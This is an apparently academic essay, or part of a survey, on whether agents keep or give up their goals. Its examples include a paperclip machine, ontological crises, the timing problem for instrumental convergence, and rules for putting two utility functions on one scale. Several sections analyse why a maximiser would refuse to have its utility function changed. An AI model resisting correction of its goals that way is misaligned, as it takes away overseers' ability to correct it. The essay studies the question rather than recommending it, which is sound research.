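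An agent may even accept a result that is worse by every function it might learn. For example, one plan might be worth 9 by the paperclip function and 5 by the staple function, and lead the agent to learn the staple function. A second plan might be worth 8 and 4, but lead it to learn the paperclip function. The agent scores each plan by the function that plan would teach it, so the first gets 5, the second gets 8, and it takes the second. This is the same error as adopting whichever utility function gives the highest number, because the scores being compared come from different functions.

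Uninfluenceable learning requires a lot of preparation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* points out that if an agent is to learn its goal by asking a parent, someone must first define "asking" and "parent". Those definitions must refer to something in the agent's model of the world, which may also change.

### When the world model no longer contains paperclips

The envelope can settle the machine's goal because the machine already has the concept of a staple. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its model of the world, including the kinds of things in it. A utility function that refers to things in the old model may have no meaning in the new one. De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its utility function defines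 by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, and it cannot plan until it resolves this *ontological crisis*.

Utility could be defined over the agent's own observations, which every model has to predict, so that it still applies when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because it would encourage wireheading, and prefers to translate the old function. If a map assigns each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several with different probabilities, the agent can score a new state using the utilities of the old states it corresponds to.

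One way to map an agent's old model to its new one is to find a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, translate back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. A computer program searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

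He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, then discovers it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle location matched the old second and third with a probability of about a half each. The translated function gives 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, as hoped.

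Other goals would translate less cleanly. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four locations. The same map gives the new fourth location a value of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. The old function gave no location half the value of another, so this intermediate value comes from the translation.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and offers it to open the discussion. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. He also allows that, with some stretching, the agent might aim for one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than it thought. An agent that stands at the right end forever loses nothing under the program's translation, but loses the full 10 under this second one. The old function cannot be used to decide which translation is correct, because it has no entry for a five-location corridor.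 The paperclips and staples case did not have this problem, because both functions could score every future.

Some concepts are certain to survive a change of model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two models that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two separated regions of a gas. Each model uses hidden variables to explain what the parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a variable in the old model is computable from those in any such new model if and only if each part alone determines the old variable.

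Anything we can read off each part separately is common to all the parts, so any variables that explain the connection between the parts must contain it. This is guaranteed only if each part is enough on its own to give the reading, because a new model might use the state of just one part as its hidden variable. Temperature comes close to meeting this condition for a gas in equilibrium, because any sizeable region gives nearly the same reading. De Blanc's agent could then keep its goal by defining it in terms of temperature rather than atoms.

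Wentworth and Lorell note that such a variable does not always exist, and they do not show that everyday concepts such as "paperclip" qualify. The guarantee also requires the two models to make the same predictions, but agents often adopt a new model because the old one predicted badly. The two models of the corridor predict different numbers of steps for walking from one end to the other.

Designers could also choose a translation rule in advance. De Blanc suggests that a programmer might define utility on one simple model and have it translated automatically to all the others before switching the agent on. The agent would then start with a complete utility function. Finding a fifth location would count as learning, like opening the envelope, and the same function would measure any loss before and after the discovery. Without such a rule, the agent has to choose a translation later, and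 the size of its loss depends on that choice.

All these cases depend on whether one evaluating function stays fixed throughout the comparison. The original paperclip function can measure the result of fifty small revisions as well as the result of one large revision. A revision of 1 per cent may limit the loss measured by that function, but it does not make the new function's values comparable with the old function's.

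## Whether giving up a goal is irrational, and whose utility should count

The paperclip machine has a reason to refuse a change to staples, because its present utility function scores the staple future at 0. Omohundro expected capable agents in general to reason this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later included goal preservation in his *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that a few means, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, *Philosophical Studies*, 2025) argues that goal preservation does not belong on the list, because an agent can abandon its goal without making a mistake about means.

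### The timing problem

Southan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rationality. *Means-rationality* is adopting suitable means to one's ends, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls instrumental rationality. *Ends-rationality* is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Someone who wants to catch a train but stays in bed lacks means-rationality, while someone who drops the plan after deciding that there is no good reason to travel is exercising ends-rationality.

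Bostrom's thesis can't draw on ends-rationality. He combines it with the *orthogonality thesis*, according to which an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. If intelligent agents chose their ends for good reasons, some goals would be more likely than others, and an agent might find good reasons to drop the goal it had. So the case for goal preservation has to come from means-rationality alone, and the timing problem is an argument that means-rationality does not supply it:

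1. At each moment, means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has at that moment.
2. While the agent still has a goal, abandoning it does not make the agent fail at that goal, because any failure comes later.
3. Once the agent has abandoned the goal, the goal is no longer one of its own, so means-rationality does not require it to take the means to that goal.
4. There is therefore no moment at which the agent fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
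5. So abandoning a goal is not instrumentally irrational.

In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She misses no cake on Monday because there is none to eat, and when she misses some on Tuesday, she no longer has the goal of eating it.

Southan and colleagues conclude only that giving up a goal is not irrational, and do not predict that agents will do so. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is rational when it does. They also do not assume that an agent changes its goal to get a higher score, as the hedonistic agent does in Everitt and colleagues' model, and Ronya gets nothing out of changing hers.

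An agent may also have other reasons to keep a goal. Gandhi might refuse the murder pill because he believes murder is wrong. A musician might keep an ambition because she would be unhappy without it. But the convergence thesis is supposed to cover agents that have no moral beliefs and no welfare, so its defenders can't appeal to either reason.

### Deciding while the agent still has the goal

The strongest reply is that an agent can be irrational in failing to protect a goal she still has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. On the first evening she still wants the wall to be blue, she knows she won't finish it without the goal, and pressing the button has no downside. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to something she wants that evening. If she doesn't press the button, she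 fails to take that means, so on this view she makes her mistake then, before she leaves the wall half painted.

The paperclip machine is in the same position. When it decides, u is its only utility function, and u already counts the paperclips that would be missing in the future.

Southan and colleagues call this reply the "delay objection". They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures that it will later lack something it needs. For example, Marian would be irrational to throw away her brushes on the first evening while still intending to paint the next day. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. Without brushes, Marian would fail on the second day at something she still wanted to do, but if she gave up the goal, she would leave the wall unfinished without ever failing at a goal she still had.

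This answer is persuasive only if means-irrationality consists in failing at one's goals, which there are good reasons to doubt. Marian might irrationally throw away her brushes and still get what she wanted because a neighbour finishes the wall for her. Or she might do everything right and lose her work to a rainstorm. Throwing away the brushes seems irrational because of what she wants and believes when she chooses to do it. By that test, letting the goal lapse is just as irrational.

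The exception is also hard to confine to goals. If Marian let someone kill her on the first evening, she would have no goals on the second day, so she would never fail at a goal while she had it. The reasoning that excuses her for losing the goal would seem to excuse this too, at least with respect to painting the wall. A defender could accept that conclusion, but then means-rationality requires much less than most people think.

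One might also question whether someone who is irrational at no moment is therefore not irrational. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it. A writer who keeps putting off a book may never write it, yet make no identifiable mistake on any given day, since a single day hardly matters. But the writer wants to finish the book the whole time, whereas Marian stops wanting a blue wall halfway through, so the comparison doesn't show that she is irrational.

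### What it means to have a goal

This disagreement is partly about what kind of thing a goal is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone may want to go swimming tonight only if he still feels like it then. Other desires have no such condition. A mother who wants her children to be safe in twenty years doesn't usually mean "provided that I still care about them".

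Whether Ronya should keep her goal depends on which kind of desire she has. Suppose she wants to refuse as few cakes as possible. If the desire is unconditional, she should keep the goal, because keeping it leads to no refusals and abandoning it leads to one. If only refusals that happen while she has the goal count against her, neither choice leads to a refusal that counts, so she can do either. Southan and colleagues need something like the second way of counting, which lets Ronya judge the future by her present goal and still treat Tuesday's refusal as irrelevant.

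Making a goal conditional does not always make an agent indifferent to losing it. If the machine wants to make as many paperclips as possible while it wants them, keeping the goal is worth 100 and changing it is worth 0, as before. The indifference arises only if the agent wants to avoid failures and does not count the end of the goal as a failure.

Both of Ronya's counts are utility functions over histories, and they represent different preferences. The paperclip machine's function is unconditional by definition, since it counts paperclips in every history. If the machine chose the staple future, it would not be maximising u, whatever we think of the timing problem. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* observes that the philosopher Totschnig seems to use "goal" and "utility function" interchangeably. Anyone who does that with an unconditional function in mind will think the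 reply about the moment of decision is plainly right.

On a looser definition, a goal is any end an agent intends to bring about for its own sake, whether or not the agent would mind losing it. Critics object that an end an agent could drop so easily is hardly a goal. If an employee says his goal is to finish a report but wouldn't care if he lost that goal overnight, his manager may suspect that he never much wanted to finish it. A defender can answer that human desires feel this way, but that the convergence thesis also covers agents that may be nothing like humans.

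An agent can fail to protect even an unconditional goal if it is extremely short-sighted. Suppose two actions each produce 10 paperclips today, but one also replaces the agent's utility function. With a discount factor of 0, the agent counts only today's paperclips, so it is indifferent between the two actions. With any higher discount factor, the paperclips lost tomorrow count against the replacement.

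Whether an agent has a means-based reason to preserve its goal therefore depends on its preferences about the future. The timing problem is a fair objection to the claim that every agent with a goal must have such a reason. It does not apply to an agent that maximises the expected value of a fixed function over histories, the kind of agent that Omohundro and Everitt et al. described.

### How often random desires favour their own survival

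If nobody knows what an agent wants, we can still ask how likely it is that its desires would lead it to preserve them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, represents an agent's desires by a function that gives a number to each way the world could turn out, and treats this function as if someone had drawn it at random. He makes three main assumptions:

- The expected number is the same for every outcome.
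- The number for an outcome is as likely to lie a given distance above this expectation as the same distance below it.
- Learning the numbers for some outcomes reveals nothing about the numbers for the others.

Given these assumptions, a single choice between two options shows no bias, because random desires are equally likely to favour either. The bias appears when one choice leads to another. In a factory version of Gallow's example, the machine can either keep its desires and then choose between paperclips and staples, or change its desires, after which it will certainly make staples.

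If the machine cares only about the product, it has no reason to change its desires. Half of the possible desires favour paperclips, and a machine with one of these should keep its desires. The other half favour staples, and a machine with one of those is indifferent because it gets staples either way.

Gallow then allows the agent to care about the change itself, so that staples made after a change may be worth more or less than staples made without one. Some desires now favour changing, but changing leads to only one outcome, whereas keeping its desires lets the machine take the better of two. Changing is best only if its outcome has a higher number than both others. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the machine keeps its desires with a probability of two-thirds. If it could choose among ten products instead of two, the probability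 would be ten-elevenths. Gallow claims only that the probability is above one half.

The result is weaker than Bostrom's thesis, though goal preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list for which Gallow finds any such bias. He cannot say how often an agent would face decisions with this structure, and some decisions favour a change. Suppose an agent wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right-hand button instead, and pressing the right-hand button makes it want to press the left. To keep its original goal, the agent would have to press the right-hand button for ever and never press the left.

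This does not answer the timing problem, because Gallow assumes that a rational agent judges every outcome by its present desires, including outcomes that follow a change of desire. He shows that, for such agents, the bias does not depend on a particular desire, such as wanting paperclips. He also grants the randomness only for the sake of argument. A system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want anything else.

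### People who expect to change

People often make choices that they expect to change what they care about. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform a person. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what it is like and they could not have learned this any other way. It is *personally transformative* if it changes their core preferences. Tasting an unfamiliar fruit may be only epistemically transformative, while having a first child can be both.

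Paul asks her readers to imagine an offer to become a vampire. All their friends have accepted it, love their new lives and recommend the change, but the friends judge the change by the preferences it gave them. People normally choose between lives by imagining each one and picking the one that seems better. Paul argues that they can't do so here, because they don't know what the new life would be like and because they would have to decide whether to judge it by their old preferences or their new ones. She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover the new life, including the preferences that come with it.

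The philosopher Richard Pettigrew answers the point about knowledge by arguing that people can treat their future utilities as unknown quantities and estimate them from what they learn about others who have had the experience. The paperclip machine's task is even easier, because it can predict exactly how many staples it will make and how v will score them. But this knowledge does not determine which preferences the machine, or a prospective parent, should use.

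Parfit's best-known example of such a conflict, also from *Reasons and Persons*, involves no gap in knowledge. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit a large estate in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent even if he later asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self and not as her husband. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke the document.

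Revoking it would be a great loss by the young man's preferences, and keeping it would be a great loss by the older man's. Parfit suggests that the wife may feel that she has commitments to two different people, and that the older man can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one. Parfit is interested in what makes someone the same person over time, but the example doesn't depend on the two men literally being different people. Even if the wife were sure that both requests came from one man, she would still have to decide which of his preferences to act on.

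In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew argues that a person whose values may change should choose by a weighted average of the utility functions of their past, present and future selves. He compares the person to a group whose members want different things. One of his characters, Aneri, is considering a career in the police and expects the job to make her value conformity more than she does now. Pettigrew leaves her considerable freedom in setting the weights.

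Giving weight to future selves is ordinary prudence. A 25-year-old who saves for retirement may care little now about comfort at 70, but he expects to care about it later. Giving weight to past selves is more controversial. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave the example of a man who decided as a boy that he would ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. The man has long since lost interest in roller coasters, and it seems odd that he should ride one for the boy's sake. Pettigrew argues that past selves deserve some weight because they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. This argument seems more plausible for someone who now benefits from years of training than for the man in Brandt's example.

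### Three answers to whose utility counts

An agent could therefore judge a decision by its present utility function, its later one, or a weighted average of both. We can compare these options using two versions of the staple example. In the first, the machine has enough wire for 100 paperclips or 50 staples, as before, and decides whether its utility function will change. In the second, the machine is in the nobleman's position because an engineer will change its function overnight whatever it does, and it must decide whether to use the wire for paperclips tonight or save it for staples tomorrow.

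| Whose utility counts | The machine controls the change | The change is coming anyway | Needs an exchange rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present self's | Keep u (100 against 0) | Make paperclips tonight (100 against 0) | No |
| The later self's | No single answer | Save the wire (50 against 0) | Only to compare different later selves |
| Both, with half the weight each | Change only if a staple is worth more than four paperclips | Save the wire only if a staple is worth more than two paperclips | Yes |

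Current-utility evaluation uses the present self's utility function. It always gives a definite answer, but the answer changes when the function does. Under this rule, the machine should use up the wire before midnight, then make staples with whatever is left. The young nobleman follows the rule when he binds his wife, and the older nobleman follows it when he tries to undo what he did, but neither can use it to convince the other.

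The later self's answer is just as definite when the change is unavoidable. When the machine controls the change, however, its decision also determines which later self judges it. The later machine will be glad to have the paperclips if it keeps u and the staples if it changes to v, so it will approve of either choice afterwards, like Paul's vampires. Comparing the two later selves' scores does not settle the choice, because 100 by u and 50 by v are not on a common scale.

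Judging the change by the later self's preferences also gives too much power to whoever causes it. A kidnapper who brainwashed his victim into loving captivity could cite the victim's new preferences in his defence. Most people would reply that preferences count for less when they are formed this way, as Sen argues about desires adapted to poverty. But that reply requires a standard for telling good changes of preference from bad ones, and that standard may not be part of either the old preferences or the new ones.

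The weighted answer avoids favouring one self, but it requires an exchange rate between u and v. When the change is coming anyway, making paperclips scores 50, half of the 100 under u, and saving the wire scores 25, half of the 50 under v, so the machine should make paperclips. If 4v replaces v, saving the wire scores 100, so the machine should save it.

When the machine controls the change, the threshold is higher, because if it keeps u, its earlier and later selves both want paperclips. Keeping u scores 100, and changing to v scores 25. The zero point of v also matters in this version, since adding 200 to v raises the score for changing to 125. When the machine doesn't control the change, it has a later self with function v whatever it does with the wire, so a constant added to v would raise both scores equally and cancel out. The selves that count can also differ from one future to another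 in Pettigrew's proposal, so he needs a scale that covers levels of utility as well as differences, and he offers a method for constructing one.

The weights can't replace an exchange rate between paperclips and staples. If the later self has a weight of one half, the machine should save its wire when a staple is worth more than two paperclips. If the later self has a weight of one fifth, a staple has to be worth more than eight paperclips. An observer who saw the machine save its wire could not tell whether it weighted its later self heavily or valued each staple highly.

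If the machine did have an exchange rate, the weighted answer would have an advantage over the other two. A machine that uses the same weights and rate before and after midnight, and still counts its earlier self once its function has changed, will make the same decision about the wire at either time. It therefore has no reason to bind its later self or to undo what its earlier self did. But such a machine would be maximising the weighted sum throughout. A machine that maximises only u has no reason to adopt that sum unless doing so would lead to more paperclips.

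## Rules for putting two utility functions on one scale

To average the machine's old and new utility functions, we need an exchange rate between paperclips and staples, but the machine's preferences do not determine one. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed rules for comparing utilities anyway.

With only two futures to choose from, the simplest rules produce a tie, so it helps to add a third. Suppose a supplier gives extra wire to any factory that makes both products, so that the machine could make 60 paperclips and 40 staples. Let r be the number of paperclips that count as equal to one staple. If u and v have equal weight, the best future depends on r:

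| Future | Output | Combined value in paperclips | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep u | 100 paperclips | 100 | r is below 1 |
| Mixed | 60 paperclips and 40 staples | 60 + 40r | r is between 1 and 6 |
| Change to v | 50 staples | 50r | r is above 6 |

A rule that fixes the units of u and v is therefore a way of choosing r.

### The same range for both functions

*Range normalisation* gives each function's worst future a score of 0 and its best a score of 1, and scales the others in proportion. The three futures score 1, 0.6 and 0 under u, and 0, 0.8 and 1 under v. This makes r equal to 2, because 50 staples count as much as 100 paperclips.

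The rule treats the two functions alike. If utility represents only preferences, a machine with u and 100 paperclips has the best result it could get, and so does a machine with v and 50 staples, so it seems arbitrary to say that one has done better than the other. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, call rules of this kind "structuralist" because they use only the structure of each agent's preferences. They cite earlier work by Isbell (1959) and Hausman (1995). Hausman argued that range normalisation is the only way to compare people's utilities if utility represents the strength of preferences.

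The result depends on which futures are on the list. Suppose someone adds a future with 200 staples, which is conceivable but which the machine cannot reach. This future now gets the top score under v, and the score for 50 staples drops from 1 to 0.25.

| Future | Score by u | Score by v | Total | Score by v with 200 staples on the list | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep u | 1.0 | 0 | **1.0** | 0 | **1.0** |
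| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.8 | **1.4** | 0.2 | **0.8** |
| Change to v | 0 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 0.25 | **0.25** |

The exchange rate falls from 2 to 0.5, and the best option switches from the mixed future to keeping u, even though the machine's options and its preferences among them haven't changed.

One could count only the futures that the agent can reach. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) calls a rule *narrow* if it rescales utilities separately for each decision, using only the options available, and *broad* if it sets one scale for all the decisions that the agent might face. A narrow rule would ignore the 200 staples, but adding an option that the machine would not choose can change how the rule ranks the others. If the machine could choose only between keeping u and the mixed future, each would score 1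 under one function and 0 under the other, so they would tie. If it could also change to v, the mixed future would lead by 0.4, even though the machine would not choose the change.

With three utility functions, narrow rules can produce circular rankings, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove. Suppose the first function has a weight of 0.4 and ranks C above B and B above A. The other two have weights of 0.3 each. The second ranks A above C and C above B, and the third ranks B above A and A above C. When only two options are available, a narrow rule gives 1 to the option each function ranks higher and 0 to the other, so the option with more total weight wins. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by the same margin, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4.

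Narrow rules also ignore how much is at stake. If the machine had to choose between one paperclip and 50 staples, a narrow rule would count the paperclip as equal to all the staples. For both reasons, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad rules, although these are harder to apply because we would have to know roughly where a future lies among all the futures that the machine might ever have to choose between.

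Even a broad range rule depends only on the extreme values. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mainly study *moral uncertainty*, in which someone does not know which moral theory is right and wants to weigh the theories by how probable she finds them. Each theory scores her options in its own units, so she too needs a common scale. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying.

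Under range normalisation, lying loses the whole range of the second theory, while saving a few lives gains less than a billionth of the range of the first. Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory were only one in a hundred million. A theory whose options fall into two groups with very different values has far more influence under this rule than one whose options nearly all have similar values.

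### An equal say for both functions

Range normalisation is one of many rules that treat functions alike. Sen pointed out that we could instead set the worst alternative at 0 and make the utilities of all the alternatives add up to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why we should match the best and worst scores rather than, say, the best and the average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues added three more rules, including *variance normalisation*, which they favour. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the *standard deviation*. Variance normalisation divides each function by its standard deviation, which gives both functions the same variance.

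If the three original futures have equal weight, the standard deviation is about 41.1 for u and 21.6 for v. Keeping u then scores 2.43, the mixed future scores 3.31, and changing to v scores 2.31. The exchange rate is 41.1 divided by 21.6, or 1.90.

| What the rule makes equal | r with three futures | r with 200 staples added |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst (range) | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Gap between best and average (Sepielli) | 2.33 | 0.47 |
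| Gap between average and worst (Sen) | 1.78 | 0.55 |
| Variance | 1.90 | 0.56 |
| Average gap between two futures | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| Average distance from the median | 2.00 | 0.76 |

All six rules favour the mixed future when the list has three futures, and keeping u when it has four. In this example, the choice of rule matters less than the choice of which futures to list.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues choose between the rules by asking which one gives every function an "equal say". This counts against Sepielli's rule and Sen's. Suppose one function scores nine futures at 0 and a tenth at −10, and another scores nine at 0 and a tenth at 10. The functions are mirror images, so they should have equal influence. Sepielli's rule rescales them so that the gap between the best and average scores is the same for both. Before rescaling, that gap is 1 for the first function and 9 for the second,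 so the rule makes avoiding the one bad future count nine times as much as reaching the one good future. Sen's rule has the opposite bias.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two more formal arguments for variance normalisation. A uniform function, which gives every future the same score, has no influence on a choice, so one way to measure a function's influence is by its distance from the nearest uniform function. If we treat the scores as coordinates, u is the point (100, 60, 0) and v is the point (0, 40, 50). The straight-line distance is about 71.2 for u and 37.4 for v. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so functions with the same variance have equal influence.

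The argument depends on using straight-line distance. If we instead add up the differences along each coordinate, the argument supports giving each utility function the same average distance from its median. If we count only the largest difference, it supports range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural choice because it treats all directions alike, but they do not think this argument is enough by itself.

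The second argument comes from voting theory. If a function gets slightly more weight in a choice between A and B, and the other functions' scores are unknown, the chance that the extra weight changes the choice from B to A is proportional to the gap between the function's scores for A and B. If the choice does change, the gain on that function's scale equals the same gap. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the gap squared, so equalizing expected gains across functions equalizes their variances. If only the chance of changing the choice matters, not the size of the gain, the argument supports equalizing the average gap between two futures instead.

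Variance normalisation is the only rule that both arguments can support, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is the best of its kind. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by one of their collaborators, describes the search for a principled rule as in a certain sense a failure. It also notes that rules of this kind can be manipulated by lying unless one function always determines the outcome. Under range normalisation, for instance, someone representing v could raise r from 0.5 to 2 by claiming that 200 staples are no better than 50.

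Variance also depends on how much weight each future has. If the future with 200 staples has a weight of only 1 per cent and the other three share the rest equally, r is 1.51 and the mixed future is still best. Taking account of the weights is an improvement on using the range of the four futures, which is the same however unlikely the 200 staples are. But we need some way to choose the weights, and equal weights depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the machine could make its 50 staples in red or in silver, which makes no difference to either function. If we list these as two futures, keeping u scores 2.36 and changing to v scores 2.43, which reverses their order.

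Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the weights from the agent's *fundamental prior*, the probabilities it would assign before it had any evidence. If they used its current probabilities, the scale would shift whenever the agent learned something. A machine that discovered it would never have enough wire for 200 staples would have to change its exchange rate between paperclips and staples, even though the discovery doesn't affect what either is worth. A fixed prior avoids this, but two observers with different priors will still get different exchange rates.

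One may also doubt that utility functions deserve an equal say. A common objection is that we can be unfair to people but not to theories, and that some theories may have more at stake than others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say is any evidence of how theories really compare. They think equal say matters more if the purpose is to keep one theory from dominating every decision, or to make a decision possible when there is no fact about how theories compare. Neither purpose clearly applies to the machine. If its owner typed "paperclips" by mistake, he has no reason to give the mistake the same influence as the correction.

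### Outcomes that matter as much as before

We can put two utility functions on one scale if there are two outcomes whose utility we take to be the same before and after the change. These outcomes work like the freezing and boiling points of water, which fix a temperature scale. Pettigrew's weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves needs such a shared scale. His character Aneri may care more about conformity after joining the police, but a bad toothache is as unwelcome to her as before, so it could serve as one of the two outcomes.

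The functions u and v share only one anchor, the idle factory. To get a second, suppose both versions of the machine also want to prevent a fire in the office next door. The old version would give up 30 paperclips to prevent it, and the new version would give up 10 staples. If preventing the fire matters equally to both, 10 staples are worth 30 paperclips, so r is 3. Keeping u is then worth 100 paperclips, the mixed future is worth 180, and the change is worth 150.

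This method, unlike normalisation, is unaffected by adding a future with 200 staples to the list. But the preferences also fit another description, in which a staple is worth one paperclip and preventing the fire matters only a third as much as it did. We can't determine which description is right from the choices either version of the machine would make.

A second shared concern could give a different answer. Perhaps the old version would give up 5 paperclips for a clean floor and the new version would give up 10 staples. With the clean floor as the anchor, r is 0.5 and the machine should keep u. The two anchors can't both be right, since the machine's interest in at least one of them must have changed.

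The choice of anchor can determine which theory prevails in most decisions, as an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues shows. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by the average. Suppose the two theories agree about the value of outcomes in a world with only one person. In a world of eight billion people, raising everyone's wellbeing by one unit then counts as one unit by the average theory and eight billion by the total theory. Someone who weighs the theories by their probability would follow the total theory in almost every decision about population, even if she thought the average theory much more likely to be true. If we assume instead that the theories agree about a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, she would almost always follow the average theory.

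To justify an anchor, we need evidence that something other than the agent's choices stayed the same. We may have such evidence for people. Pettigrew takes utility to measure the strength of desires, and stronger desires not only affect choices but also cause more hope beforehand and more disappointment afterwards. If the police officer dreads toothache as much as she used to, that is a reason to use toothache as an anchor. Greaves and Lederman describe a similar proposal, which takes it as a basic fact that one person wants something more than another does, and say that philosophers have hardly explored it. An anchor for the paperclip machine has no such support unless the machine also has something like hope or dread.

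### Preferences about which agent to be

Harsanyi hoped to compare people's utilities by using *extended preferences*, which rank combinations of goals and circumstances. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. A single ranking of such alternatives covers both people. If someone's extended preferences also cover lotteries over these alternatives and satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a single utility function represents them and provides a common unit.

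The idea seems to require imagining something impossible, because Makena could not be Laurence. Greaves and Lederman reply that preferences can be about who one is within a world as well as about whole states of the world, just as a person who knows every fact on a map may still wonder where on it she is. It makes sense to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus.

Suppose an engineer has preferences about which version of the machine to be. She regards the two versions as equally badly off if they make nothing, and otherwise accepts each version's own utilities. She is indifferent between being the old version with 100 paperclips and a gamble on being the new version, with an 80 per cent chance of 50 staples and a 20 per cent chance of none. By her standard, 100 paperclips are worth 40 staples, so r is 2.5 and the mixed future is best.

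A second engineer might be indifferent between being the new version with 50 staples and taking a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of being the old version with 100 paperclips and a 60 per cent chance of getting nothing. For him, 50 staples are worth 40 paperclips, so r is 0.8 and the machine should keep u. Both engineers can put the two utility functions on a common scale, but their scales differ.

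Harsanyi thought such disagreements would disappear if people described the alternatives fully enough. One person might prefer an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, and another a quiet life with a taste for quiet. He believed this difference must have causes, such as the two people's genes and upbringing, and that everyone would rank the alternatives the same way if the descriptions included those causes.

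Broome objects that this argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Greaves and Lederman use Broome's example of Olga, who values intellectual achievement, and Neil, who values high earnings. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a banker with a banker's tastes. Adding the banker's upbringing to the description of the second option does not change this preference, because her own upbringing still affects how she ranks the options.

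If extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them into one ranking, which runs into the difficulties that Arrow's theorem describes. Greaves and Lederman set this problem aside and raise another. They assume that a person is better off to the extent that her own preferences are satisfied, the view that Harsanyi's method was meant to support. Consider four alternatives, in which either Olga or Neil, each with their own tastes, is either an academic or a banker. The following rankings then lead to a circle:

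- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because that is her own preference.
- Both people would rather be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because that is his own preference.
- Both people would rather be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic.

Suppose a ranking of wellbeing must respect each person's preferences about their own life, and also anything that everyone agrees on. Then the four alternatives here form a cycle, in which each is better than the next and the last is better than the first. This can be avoided only if everyone's extended preferences rank each person's possible lives as that person does. Greaves and Lederman see no reason why they must. Olga, for example, may think so little of a banker's tastes that, of two lives in which she has them, she prefers the one in which they are frustrated.

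A defender could reply that fully informed and rational people would know which lives are better and would not prefer the worse ones. They would therefore have to respect one another's rankings of their own lives, but they might still disagree about whether Olga's life is better than Neil's. If they can disagree, neither life is better and the two are not equally good. In a large population somebody would disagree about almost any such pair, so hardly any comparisons between people would remain.

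If rational people can't disagree in their extended preferences, the account becomes circular. A preference is rational only if it matches the facts about who is better off, but the account derives those facts from rational preferences. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 equals 2 because rational agents believe it, and then defining a rational agent as one with true beliefs about arithmetic. They conclude that extended preferences can't support comparisons of wellbeing.

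This matters for changes of goal as well as for comparisons between people. Greaves and Lederman point out that a person whose preferences change fundamentally could count as two individuals, or "preference-slices", one before the change and one after. If extended preferences did make people comparable, they would make these slices comparable too.

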